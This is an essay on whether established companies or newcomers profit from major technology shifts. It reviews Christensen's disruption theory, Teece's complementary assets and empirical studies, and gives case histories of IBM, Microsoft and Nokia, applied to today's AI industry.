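Christensen's main example was the disk drive, which stores a computer's data. Around 1980 the makers of 8-inch drives sold mainly to minicomputer companies, which wanted more storage every year. The new 5.25-inch drives held much less and cost more per megabyte, so minicomputer companies had no use for them. The early buyers were makers of desktop computers, then a small market. A manager at an established drive maker had a limited budget and good reason to spend it on higher-capacity drives for existing customers. But the small drives improved until they held enough for minicomputers, and by then the new companies had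 more experience making them than the established ones.

An entrant can win those customers without ever matching the incumbent's product. Suppose the best customers need performance of 60, and their needs grow by 15% a year. The incumbent's product starts at 100 and the entrant's at 25, and both improve by 50% a year. After four years the customers need about 105 and the entrant offers about 127. The incumbent's product, at about 506, is still four times as good, but customers have little use for the extra performance and may prefer a product that is cheaper, smaller or simpler.

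Large companies also have reason to ignore such products because the early markets are too small to affect their growth. At a company that needs tens of billions of dollars in new revenue each year, a manager who proposes a product with $100 million in sales will struggle to get the best engineers. Christensen therefore recommended giving the product to a separate unit, small enough for early sales to matter and free to take customers from the parent company.

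In 1996 Christensen and Joseph Bower presented their theory as an alternative to Tushman and Anderson's. Established disk-drive makers had led the industry in adopting difficult new components when their customers wanted better performance. In their view, an incumbent can usually acquire new skills when its best customers demand the resulting improvement. If a technology is hard to master but popular with existing customers, Tushman and Anderson would expect incumbents to struggle with it, while Christensen would expect them to succeed.

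Generative AI only partly fits Christensen's pattern. The first version of ChatGPT was less reliable than a search engine, as the theory requires, but each answer used more computing power than an ordinary search. It also spread quickly among office workers, programmers and students, many of whom were already customers of the large technology companies, and those companies soon took it seriously.

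### Who profits from an invention?

The first company to launch a product may not be the one that profits from it. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. General Electric's medical division, which had a strong reputation and service network in hospitals, entered later and did much better.

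David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained such outcomes in a 1986 paper, which he later revised. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* begins with how easily others can copy an invention. Patents protect new chemical products fairly well, but competitors can design around many other patents at modest cost. Some companies can keep a method secret, as Coca-Cola has with its syrup. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build whatever else it needs.

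When an invention is easy to copy, profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and customer support. Teece separates generic assets, which are available to anyone, from specialised ones. Most of the equipment for making running shoes is generic, so owning it gives a company little bargaining power. A sales and repair network that hospitals trust is specialised. It takes years to build, and a company with a new scanner cannot easily do without one.

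The division of profit depends on bargaining, as a small change to the earlier example shows. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year and an outside technology would raise this to 14. If one company controls the technology and only the incumbent can bring it to customers, they have to bargain over the extra 4. If two suppliers offer equally good versions, the incumbent can make them compete until the price is close to the cost of supply, and keep almost all of the extra profit. If there is one supplier and many companies could sell the product equally well, the supplier can make those companies compete and keep almost all of the extra profit itself.

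Rothaermel and Hill combined this theory with Tushman and Anderson's. They argued that incumbents as a group can gain from a technology that makes their research skills obsolete if selling it requires specialised assets they already own. Biotechnology threatened drug companies' methods of discovering medicines, but many biotechnology firms worked with them to bring drugs to market. When the necessary assets are generic, entrants can sell the technology without incumbents' help, and an incumbent may have to buy an entrant outright. Rothaermel and Hill therefore expected cash to matter more in these industries. Their evidence from four industries broadly supported the theory.

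In Teece's account, complementary assets matter little early in a new industry, when companies are competing over the basic design of the product. They become important once one design wins, production expands and companies start competing on price. AI products are still changing quickly, from chatbots to features inside existing software to agents that carry out whole tasks. The theory is therefore compatible with an entrant leading early and the incumbents recovering later.

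In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) applied these ideas to AI several years before ChatGPT. He classed AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and leads to new products in many industries. He argued that the pioneers of such technologies usually capture only a tiny part of the value the technologies create. Much deep-learning software was already free to use, so a company needed something else to profit from it, such as plenty of good data and a distinctive product. Teece also thought machine learning would probably be most profitable when a company trained it for its own narrow purpose. General-purpose models have since outperformed many specialised ones, which may have made some companies' private data less valuable than he expected.

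Google's experience supports the point about copying. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. The strongest models are much harder to copy than a published design, because training them takes large data centres and scarce expertise, but several companies have managed it. Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download, although these are some months behind the best.

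The theory can overstate an incumbent's advantage if the new technology makes that company's complementary assets less useful. For a consumer chatbot, distribution was close to a generic asset. OpenAI reached hundreds of millions of people through a website and app stores, without Google's search page or Microsoft's sales staff.

### Applying the theories to AI

| Theory | Incumbents tend to keep value if | Incumbents tend to lose value if |
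|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect (Arrow) | Entrants cannot reach the market | Entrants can reach it, and the incumbent delays to protect old profits |
| Pre-emption (Gilbert and Newbery) | Early investment keeps rivals out | Rivals can enter anyway |
| Uncertain research (Reinganum) | The new product is only moderately better and rivals look likely to succeed | The new product would make the old one obsolete and rivals look unlikely to succeed |
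| Competence (Tushman and Anderson) | Existing skills carry over | The technology requires different skills |
| Architecture (Henderson and Clark) | Components change but fit together as before | Familiar components fit together in a new way |
| Disruption (Christensen) | The best customers want the new product | The best customers reject it at first, and it improves faster than their needs grow |
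| Complementary assets (Teece) | The technology is easy to copy and incumbents own specialised assets | The technology is hard to copy, or the necessary assets are generic |

The theories favour incumbents most in cloud computing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon already knew how to run large data centres, their customers were asking for AI, and AI sales mostly added to existing sales. Many of those customers keep their data with one provider and would find it expensive to move. The main disagreement is about architecture. An AI data centre contains familiar components, but thousands of chips have to work together as one machine, which changes the networking, power and cooling. This helped specialists such as CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, enter the market. Computing power is also partly a generic asset. It sells at high prices during a shortage, but when supply catches up, the incumbents'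 advantage will depend more on the data and software their customers keep with them.

The theories differ most sharply on search advertising. Google had a very profitable product to protect. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't open one to the public until March 2023, when it released Bard, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Arrow and Reinganum would predict this delay from an incumbent that thought a serious rival was unlikely, though Google may also have worried about false answers. Once ChatGPT made a rival certain, Google lost much of its reason to wait. Google still has relationships with millions of advertisers and controls the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, so Teece's theory suggests it can profit from a technology that others brought to the public first.

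Henderson and Clark's theory gives a less favorable prediction for Google. AI Mode uses familiar components, including a web index, a language model and an advertising auction. But the old business depended on people clicking links on a page of results, and a conversation changes how the answer, the advertisement and the purchase fit together. AI Mode's lower revenue per search is consistent with this problem, but the reason could also simply be that the product is new and carries few advertisements so far.

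In office software, Microsoft can sell AI as a more expensive version of what customers already have, so the replacement effect looks small. Its corporate contracts, its security controls and the documents customers store with it are specialised assets. In September 2025 it began offering models from Anthropic alongside OpenAI's in its Copilot assistant, which strengthened its bargaining position with both. But Microsoft charges for each user, so if AI lets a customer do the same work with fewer employees, Microsoft loses subscriptions and the replacement effect returns. Agents could also make Word and Excel less important by creating and editing files for people who rarely open either program. Under Teece's theory, whichever company controls the agent would then have the advantage, even if the files remain in Microsoft's format.

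At Meta, AI builds on existing skills in ranking posts and choosing advertisements, and advertisers want the improvements. From 2023 Meta also released its Llama language models for others to download. This makes sense under Teece's theory, because a company that earns money from users and advertisers loses little by giving away a technology that others can copy. The theories differ on how long those users will remain an advantage. A network of friends is hard for an entrant to build, but TikTok attracted a huge audience by recommending videos from strangers, and entertainment made by AI would depend even less on a person's friends.

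## What do studies of past technology shifts show about established companies?

Some companies fit each theory of why established companies win or lose, so individual examples can't show how often incumbents survive a technology shift. Researchers have therefore counted outcomes across many products, companies and industries, but their results look contradictory. Incumbents launched about three-quarters of major new household and office products after the Second World War, yet older companies received less than a fifth of the stock-market gains that followed the spread of computers.

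### Who launches new products?

In many accounts of innovation, an established company turns away an inventor whose own firm later displaces it. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested how common this is. They identified 93 important innovations since 1850 in 49 types of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. Over four years, their team used books and articles from the time of each innovation to trace which company first sold it.

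The researchers found reliable information on 64 innovations. Three experts rated how much each differed from the old technology and how much more it offered customers, and 53 scored high enough on both to count as radical. The researchers defined an incumbent as any company that already sold the previous generation of the product.

| First seller of the radical innovation | Before the Second World War | After the war |
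|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 27% | 74% |
| Outsider | 73% | 26% |
| Company with more than 2,500 employees | 17% | 74% |

Chandy and Tellis suggest that new technologies had become too complex for lone inventors, and that large companies had learned to give their divisions more independence. The watchmaker Seiko, for example, had two of its divisions compete on new technology, and in 1969 became the first company to sell an analogue quartz watch.

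The percentages imply only 23 postwar innovations, 17 of them from incumbents, so incumbents' true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. That share also combines all incumbents, so a single company's chance of producing the next innovation can be much lower. If five incumbents compete in a market and are equally likely to launch the next product, each has a chance of only about 15%.

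In this count, an innovation can be an incumbent's success even if the market leader failed to pursue it. Haloid, a medium-sized maker of photographic copiers later renamed Xerox, introduced the dry copier in 1951 after Kodak and other large incumbents had turned the technology down.

Some companies also gained little from being the first to sell a product, as EMI did with its scanner. MITS sold the first desktop computer in 1975 and Osborne the first portable one in 1981, and neither company lasted long. The sample leaves out failed products, so it can't show how much incumbents spent on innovations that nobody bought.

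Later research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul also found that incumbents had an advantage. They were more likely than smaller companies to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*.

### The disk-drive makers

Christensen developed his theory of disruption from the disk-drive industry. He found that of the 17 companies making disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or sold their disk-drive business by 1995. Another 129 companies entered the industry in those years, and 109 of them also failed. The failure rate was therefore about 94% for the original companies and 84% for the newcomers. Many newcomers arrived late in the period and had less time to fail, so the real difference may have been smaller.

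*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) uses the disk drive industry's annual directories to follow companies through four changes in drive size. Only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size, and those that did started about two years later than entrants. This comparison overstates how well entrants did, because the data leave out companies that tried to enter but never brought out the new drive.

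Igami then built a model of the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, to find out why incumbents were slow:

1. Sales data showed how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones, and therefore how much of an incumbent's old business a new drive would take.
2. From these estimates, Igami calculated the profit each company would make with any given number of competitors.
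3. He searched for the costs of adopting the new drive that best explained when companies had adopted it, entered or left, assuming that they looked ahead and tried to maximise profit.
4. He removed one motive at a time and ran the model again.

The result is the difference between the percentages of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over several years.

| Version of the model | Average gap |
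|---|---|
| All motives included | 10.3 points |
| Incumbents run old and new drives as separate companies | 5.3 points |
| Companies ignore their effect on rivals' decisions | 16.5 points |
| Incumbents and entrants face the same adoption cost | 51.7 points |

In this version of the paper, fear of cannibalisation accounts for about half of incumbents' delay in adopting the new drives, compared with at least 57% in the published version (Igami, 2017). Incumbents' strong motive to enter before rivals shortened the delay. In the model, the adoption rate among the remaining incumbents peaked at 37% in 1988, then fell to 1% because about a dozen companies already sold the new drives and another would have earned little.

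The estimates in the last row of the table are only weak evidence against the idea that incumbents were clumsy. Adopting the new drive cost an incumbent 1.99 in the model's units and an entrant 4.60, but the entrant's figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry. Subtracting the roughly 4.00 that a company could recover by selling its business when it left gives an entrant's cost of about 0.60, so entrants may have been better at developing the drive itself. The model also assumes that everyone correctly foresaw demand and production costs, which real managers could not have done.

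In this model, an incumbent that delays moving to the new technology is maximising its profit. If the old drives are still profitable, waiting can be right for shareholders even though the company loses market share and eventually disappears.

King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, cites two studies of disk drives that contradict the basic predictions of Christensen's theory. In one, Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that companies with more experience selling older drives were more likely to enter the new markets, whereas Christensen's theory implies that existing customers would hold them back.

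### Checking Christensen's other cases

Christensen argued that his theory should be tested against many historical cases. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), King and Baljir Baatartogtokh therefore took all 77 examples from his first two books on the subject and questioned about 80 experts on the industries involved. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh accepted the answer that supported Christensen. They told the experts that "floundered" meant losing significant market share.

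| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what most customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond but didn't | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four elements were unrelated, about 4.5 of the 77 cases would have all of them by chance (77 × 53/77 × 17/77 × 47/77 × 48/77). Seven cases had all four, which is too close to 4.5 to show that the elements tend to occur together, as they should if the first three lead to the fourth.

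The economist Joshua Gans objects to parts of this test in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015). Gans argues that the theory applies only to well-run companies that are improving their products, so the 24 cases without such companies should not count against it. He also considers excessive improvement, the element most cases lack, a side issue. With these changes, many cases would no longer count against the theory. But Gans would also require that the company suffered damage from which it never recovered, which would exclude other cases. Baatartogtokh replied that a diversified company can lose one market and survive in the rest, so requiring the whole company to collapse would be too strict.

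Leading companies lost significant market share in 48 of the 77 cases, a rough failure rate of 62%. The rate in a random sample of technology shifts would probably be lower, because Christensen chose these cases to illustrate how new technologies displace established companies, and the scoring favoured his theory.

In 30 of the 77 cases, the experts did not think incumbents could have responded effectively. Postal services, for example, could not easily have become email companies. King thinks the old steel companies' troubles came more from inherited costs than from neglecting a new technology, so they would have struggled even if their managers had known Christensen's theory.

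### When old assets keep their value

Investing in a new technology is not enough to save an established company. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the companies that made typesetting machines for printers from 1886 to 1990. The industry went through three radical changes as machines that cast type in hot metal gave way to photographic, electronic and finally laser machines. Established makers spent heavily on the new machines, but theirs were often worse than the newcomers'.

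Established companies lost their market in some technology shifts and kept it in others. Tripsas attributes much of the difference to specialised complementary assets, such as a typesetting machine manufacturer's library of typefaces. Printers wanted particular typefaces, so a manufacturer with a large library of its own could sell an inferior machine while it learned to build a better one. A newcomer had to build a library before many printers would consider its machine.

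A researcher who studies a single industry usually knows which companies survived before deciding which assets mattered. Rothaermel and Hill reduced this problem by predicting how each type of asset would affect established companies' performance, then using 26 years of data to compare performance before and after a technology shift. But they studied only four industries, so some other difference between those industries could explain the results that supported their theory.

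### Who gained market value?

A company can survive a technology shift while most of the new wealth goes to others. The total value of listed American companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed near that level for a decade, and reached 132% by 1996. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic et al., 2000) reports that companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996.

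In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) argue that the stock market's fall and later rise had the same cause. Investors came to expect that computers would displace old technologies, so the shares of existing companies fell. The companies that would benefit were still private or did not exist yet, so the market did not reflect their future profits until these companies were listed in the 1980s.

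A calculation shows how prices could fall so early. At a discount rate of 9%, a company that will earn $1 a share each year forever is worth $11.11 a share. If investors learn that a new technology will end those profits after ten years, the value falls by 42%, to $6.42 a share.

*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that established companies at the time were not ready for information technology and that investors saw this in advance. As evidence, Jovanovic notes that the shares that fell most in 1973 and 1974 belonged to industries that would later use computers heavily, and that households spent more of their income, as they might if they expected to become richer. He rejects the rise in oil prices as an explanation because companies that used a lot of oil did no worse than others.

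These arguments don't rule out other causes. Inflation was also rising, and if it led investors to require a return of 12% instead of 9%, the company in the example would lose a quarter of its value without any new technology. Share prices in Britain fell even further. For the explanation to hold, investors must also have recognised the microprocessor's importance within about two years of its launch, before anyone had sold a personal computer.

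Shareholders in the older group also did better than the figure of less than a fifth suggests, because total market value rises when young companies sell new shares and falls when older companies pay out cash. A newly listed company may also run an old business. For example, the seven regional telephone companies created by the 1984 break-up of AT&T took over businesses that had served the same customers for decades.

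Jovanovic's account of share returns is more favorable to large companies. From 1974 to 1982, small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four. Large companies then caught up, and by 1990 the ratio between the two groups had returned to its 1968 level. Jovanovic thinks takeovers and share options pushed managers to adopt the new technology, but part of the recovery came from younger companies that had become large.

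Older companies as a group also declined gradually. Companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of total market value each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. A group loses half its share in 31 years at the first rate and in 20 years at the second.

Jovanovic's evidence covers only two major technologies, electricity and computing. In 2000 he extended the interval between them to suggest that the next one might arrive in 2040 and that the leaders of the computer age would then decline. AI arrived well before then. Shares in the largest technology companies rose strongly in the years after ChatGPT appeared, unlike in the 1970s, when they fell.

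In a 2017 study, Leonid Kogan and co-authors estimated the value of American companies' patents from 1926 to 2010, based on how each owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. A company's profits and output tended to grow after it produced valuable patents, and to shrink over the following years if only its competitors produced them. However, patents cover only some inventions, and AI companies often keep their methods secret or publish them instead.

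### How much do producers keep?

Most economic growth comes from established companies, according to a 2019 study by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow. They used job records from private nonfarm American businesses from 1983 to 2013. Young companies employed too few people to account for most productivity growth. Jobs also moved between companies less abruptly than they would have if newcomers were constantly taking over other companies' markets. The economists inferred from this that growth came more from established companies improving their own products than from companies displacing each other's products.

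The study had no direct data on products, and it counted a company as new only for its first five years. By that rule, OpenAI, founded in 2015, was already an incumbent when it released ChatGPT in 2022. The result shows that growth does not depend mainly on very young companies, but not that one era's market leaders produce the next era's growth.

Productivity growth also does not necessarily bring companies much profit. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that producers kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in the American economy between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest, mainly through lower prices. He found that innovators at first captured about 7% of the benefit, but this extra profit faded by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

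The constant-growth formula for share prices gives almost the same answer. Suppose an innovation produces benefits of $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 9%, those benefits are worth 100/0.09, or $1,111. The producer earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Those earnings are worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or about $24. The producer's share is 24/1,111, or 2.2%.

Nordhaus inferred the figure from economy-wide productivity, prices and profits, so it averages over companies with very different degrees of protection from competitors. Microsoft surely kept more than 2.2% of the benefit of Windows. The data also end before search engines and social networks became large businesses. Still, the estimate suggests that the size of AI's benefits is a poor guide to the size of any company's profits. If AI produced benefits worth $50 trillion in today's money, a 2.2% share would be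 $1.1 trillion for all producers combined.

### Why the results differ

The researchers asked different questions about different groups of companies, although they all wrote about incumbents or established firms.

| Study | Which companies count as established | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandy and Tellis | Sellers of the previous product | Share of radical innovations they launched first | 74% after the war |
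| Igami | Makers of the previous drive size | Ever made the next size | About half |
| King and Baatartogtokh | Leading companies in Christensen's cases | Did not lose significant market share | 38% |
| Jovanovic | Companies on major exchanges in 1968 | Share of the rise in market value, 1981–96 | Under 20% |
| Garcia-Macia and co-authors | Companies at least five years old | Share of productivity growth | More than half |

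A company can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives, was late to sell 3.5-inch ones, but it remains one of the world's largest disk-drive companies. Kodak adopted digital photography and once held 28% of the North American market for digital cameras, as King recounts. It still went bankrupt, because digital cameras earned thin margins and their owners did not need to keep buying film. Its rival Fujifilm used its skill with chemical films to make coatings for flat screens and other products, and digital cameras came to make up only about 5% of its business.

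Selection bias can also make incumbents seem to fail more often than they do. Chandy and Tellis point out that people notice a large company's fall more readily than its survival. Suppose incumbents survive 60 out of 100 technology shifts, and authors write about half of the failures but only a tenth of the survivals. Readers will then find 20 stories of failure and 6 of survival, and may conclude that incumbents fail 77% of the time when the true rate is 40%.

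Company data can mislead in the same direction, as *too big to succeed or to big to fail* (2012) explains. Suppose 10 large incumbents and 100 small entrants try to adopt a new technology, and a fifth of each group succeeds. The eight incumbents that fail can survive for years on their old business, while the 80 entrants that fail soon close. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will see that 2 of 10 incumbents use the new technology, compared with all 20 remaining entrants, even though both groups succeeded at the same rate.

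### Applying the record to a few giants

Allowing for these biases, an incumbent's chance of keeping a strong position in a market through a major technology shift seems to be about one half. About half of the disk-drive makers adopted the next generation, and even in a list of cases chosen to show leading companies suffering serious losses, 38% avoided them. The postwar product launches suggest that incumbents, at least as a group, can often do better.

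That estimate is too rough to predict what will happen to Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. If each had an independent 50% chance of keeping its position, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three did and the same chance that none did, so any result would be compatible with the historical rate. Their chances are also linked because they face the same technology, and a cheap AI model that anyone could download might affect all of them at once.

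The companies in these studies also differ from today's giants in ways that could matter. Most of the disk-drive entrants and many of the incumbents depended on one kind of product, whereas Microsoft could lose ground in office software and still grow in cloud computing. Chandy and Tellis classed a company as large if it had more than 2,500 employees, and Microsoft has more than 200,000. A larger company can fund more attempts at innovation, but their data can't show whether that advantage keeps growing at eighty times their threshold.

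A bigger gap in the evidence is that these studies record whether companies launched a product, survived or gained value, but mostly leave out how much the companies spent. General Electric counts as a successful incumbent in Chandy and Tellis's sample because it introduced the fluorescent lamp in 1938, and it would still count if the lamp had cost ten times as much to develop. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI may keep their customers and still not earn a good return.

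## How did IBM, Microsoft, Nokia, Cisco, Google and Facebook fare in earlier shifts?

Counts of surviving companies don't include what the survivors earned or what their shareholders received. The table covers both, using the accounts and share prices of six technology companies for ten years from the year a new technology began to matter to each business. Earlier growth is the average yearly rise in revenue over the five years before that period, profit is net profit, and the share-price figures exclude dividends.

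| Company and shift | Start | Earlier growth | Profit at start, after 5 years, after 10 years | Share price, yearly change | S&P 500, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, personal computers | 1981 | 12% | $3.6bn, $4.8bn, −$2.8bn | +5% | +13% |
| Microsoft, web browsers | 1995 | 38% | $1.5bn, $9.4bn, $12.3bn | +17% | +7% |
| Cisco, the internet | 1995 | 95% | $0.4bn, $2.7bn, $5.7bn | +15% | +7% |
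| Nokia, smartphones | 2007 | 11% | €7.2bn, −€3.1bn, −€1.5bn | −17% | +6% |
| Google, smartphones | 2007 | 107% | $4.2bn, $10.7bn, $12.7bn | +12% | +6% |
| Microsoft, cloud computing | 2010 | 9% | $18.8bn, $12.2bn, $44.3bn | +23% | +12% |
| Facebook, smartphones | 2012 | 102% | $0.1bn, $15.9bn, $23.2bn | +16% | +10% |

Famous cases like these can't provide a success rate, but they help to explain why shareholders did well or badly.

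### IBM and the personal computer

In 1981 IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that big organisations used for their accounts and records. A year later it was the world's most valuable company, according to Fortune (2025). But its revenue had been growing only slightly faster than the US economy, which was growing by about 11% a year in a period of high inflation.

Personal computers (PCs) had begun as machines for hobbyists and were starting to reach offices. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) found that IBM's managers saw PCs as a chance to grow, since they did not yet threaten mainframes. IBM gave a division in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to produce a machine and let it act like a start-up. The division bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, published technical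 details so that others could make software and accessories, and sold the computers through shops such as Sears. The chief executive protected the division from the rest of the company. Any senior manager who objected to its plans had to travel to headquarters at once to defend the objection, and nobody did so for a year.

The division officially forecast sales of about 200,000 PCs, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC business had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. IBM's total revenue rose from $29.1 billion in 1981, according to IBM's own yearly record, to $50.1 billion in 1985.

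Bresnahan and colleagues attribute the later trouble to diseconomies of scope, the extra costs of running two businesses inside one company. A company can give a new division its own staff, factory and budget, but the old and new businesses still share the company's reputation. IBM's mainframe customers paid high prices for reliable machines that changed slowly. PC buyers wanted cheap, adequate machines quickly, and a division that served them well would sometimes sell a bad one. In late 1983 the PC division announced the PCjr, a home computer with a keyboard that reviewers ridiculed. A small company would have been happy with the PCjr's sales, but the mainframe divisions complained that the publicity was damaging IBM's name. IBM's salespeople also resented losing commission on sales made by Sears.

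Senior managers settled these disputes in favour of the old business. The PC division lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983 and control of sales to dealers in January 1985. Its products then had to pass through IBM's usual committees, and they arrived later and cost more than competitors' machines. In 1986 Compaq, which made IBM-compatible PCs, was the first to use Intel's new 386 processor. IBM replaced its whole range in 1987 with the PS/2 and expected rivals to license the patented design. Rivals kept developing the old design instead, and by 1994 IBM was no longer the largest PC maker, according to *The IBM PC* in Communications of the ACM.

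The reorganisation can't explain all of IBM's losses in PCs. IBM's market share fell from 76% in 1983 to 26% in 1986, according to TechRadar's *A comprehensive history of the PC*, so rivals were gaining customers before most of the committees' products appeared. IBM bought its PCs' main parts from suppliers, and other companies could buy the same parts. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that IBM needed this open design to enter the market in time, and they accept that nobody can know how an independent division would have done.

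IBM could also have bought more of its suppliers. Loomis (1993), in *Dinosaurs?*, recounts that IBM paid $640 million for a fifth of Intel in the early 1980s and sold the stake a few years later. By 1993 those shares would have been worth $3.6 billion. Microsoft and Intel, which controlled the two parts of a PC that other companies found hardest to copy, had a combined market value of $48 billion by then, while IBM's was $30 billion.

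IBM's losses began in 1991, when smaller systems were taking business from mainframes, and reached $8.1 billion in 1993. The PC was not the main cause of this financial crisis. IBM earned $6.5 billion in 1985, according to IBM (2003), and $6.0 billion in 1990, according to IBM (2001). In 1993 it cut its quarterly dividend from 54 cents to 25 cents, as INPUT (2015) reported. Its shares sold for $59 in January 1994, down from $175 in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Look to Thomas Watson's Past for IBM's Future*.

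IBM's share price passed its 1987 peak in 1997. In its annual report for that year, IBM credited much of its growth to services, such as running other companies' computer systems. Services revenue had grown from about $4 billion to $19.3 billion in seven years. Large organisations bought these services partly because they trusted IBM, so the reputation that had caused conflict in PCs helped the company recover in a business that suited it.

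### Microsoft and the web browser

By 1995 Microsoft's Windows ran on almost all PCs. Netscape's web browser threatened it because developers could write programs to run inside the browser, on any kind of computer. Microsoft had expected a slower shift and was preparing an online service called MSN, so it had to change its plans quickly. It set up an internet division that grew to 4,500 people and took about two and a half years to produce a browser, Internet Explorer, that nearly matched Netscape's.

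Control of distribution mattered as much as quality. Microsoft required PC makers to include Internet Explorer and pressed them to leave Netscape out. It paid small internet providers to do the same. America Online (AOL), the largest provider, asked for a place on the Windows desktop instead of money, which would put it in competition with MSN. Microsoft agreed, and many MSN employees left.

Bresnahan and colleagues found the same kind of conflict at Microsoft as at IBM. The browser team wanted its product on every computer, including Apple's and those with old versions of Windows. The Windows division wanted the browser to work only with the newest version of Windows, to give people a reason to upgrade. During the contest with Netscape, senior managers usually sided with the browser team. Once Microsoft was clearly winning, they put the browser under the Windows division, and many of the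 people who wanted to build internet businesses left.

Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market by 2003. American courts found that some of Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers and internet providers broke competition law. The browser was free, so Microsoft's return on it came from protecting Windows and Office. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that Microsoft gave up opportunities in search, online shopping and social networks. They decline to call this choice a mistake because it preserved what they describe as the two largest profit streams ever created.

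### Microsoft's flat years

Microsoft's shares reached almost $60 in December 1999, adjusted for a later share split. At the end of 2012 they cost about $27, a little under half as much. Earnings per share tripled from $0.85 in the 2000 financial year to $2.58 in 2013, but the P/E fell from 70 to about 10. Dividends of about $7.50 a share offset less than a quarter of the loss. The price didn't pass its 1999 peak until October 2016.

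Much of that fall came from the high starting price. Under the required-growth formula, if the P/E started at 70 and settled at 20 after ten years, earnings would have had to grow about 24% a year to give investors 9% a year. Earnings grew about 9% a year over those 13 years. But a P/E of 10 was low even for a mature company, and by 2012 investors had a reason to expect decline because people were buying phones and tablets instead of PCs.

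Microsoft entered the phone market early. About 12% of the smartphones sold in 2007 ran its Windows Mobile system, which phone makers paid to use. Google then offered Android to phone makers for free. Microsoft introduced a redesigned system, Windows Phone, in 2010, but developers were already writing apps for the iPhone and Android, and few customers wanted a phone without those apps. Windows Phone's share of smartphone sales was about 3% in 2013. That year Microsoft agreed to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7 billion, and in 2015 it wrote off almost the entire purchase.

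### Microsoft and the cloud

Microsoft launched its cloud service in 2010, four years after Amazon's. The service threatened sales of Microsoft's server software, because customers who rented computing power needed fewer copies. Microsoft was also replacing one-off sales of Office with subscriptions, which bring in less money at first.

This time Microsoft let the new business make choices that didn't serve the old one. Its cloud service was called Windows Azure, but in 2012 Microsoft began letting customers use it to run Linux, the main rival to Windows on servers. Satya Nadella, who had led the cloud business, became chief executive in 2014. He released Office for Apple's iPad within two months, renamed the service Microsoft Azure and broke up the Windows division in 2018. At the end of the browser contest, by contrast, Microsoft had shifted control toward the Windows business.

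The cloud also suited Microsoft better than phones did. Companies that already used its server software and trusted it with their data could buy Azure from the same salespeople. By 2020 Azure had about a fifth of the market for rented computing power, behind Amazon. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose from about 3% of revenue in 2010 to 11% in 2020, and its operating profit more than doubled.

Shareholders gained from this growth and from a low starting price. The shares cost about 10 times forward earnings at the end of 2010, so investors had paid little or nothing for the cloud business. If they had paid 30 times earnings, the same later price would have returned about 10% a year instead of 23%.

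### Nokia and the smartphone

Nokia sold 437 million phones in 2007, nearly two-fifths of the world total. It made about half of all smartphones. Apple released the iPhone that June, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. By mid-2013 Nokia's share of the smartphone market was about 3%.

Nokia's phone business collapsed despite ample funding. Nokia spent about €5.6 billion on research and development in 2007, including its telephone-network business, while Apple spent $0.8 billion on all its products. Nokia was very good at making reliable phones in huge numbers and distributing them worldwide. Its smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system designed for small memories and physical keys. Symbian was slow to adapt to touchscreens, and its many versions made it awkward for outside developers to work with. Apple and Google treated the phone as a small computer whose value depended on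 apps, which changed how familiar components fit together.

Nokia's decline was hard to see in its sales at first. It sold about 100 million smartphones in 2010, nearly 50% more than the year before, but the market grew faster. In a 2016 study based on 76 interviews, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy found that fear made the problem worse. Senior managers feared competitors and pressed for quick results, while middle managers feared their bosses and gave them overly optimistic reports about Symbian. The managers were recalling events after the failure, so some may have found fear easier to admit than poor judgement.

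In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Windows Phone. Its first Windows model went on sale that November, so for nine months it sold phones running software it had said it would abandon. Its smartphone sales fell to 77 million in 2011 and 35 million in 2012.

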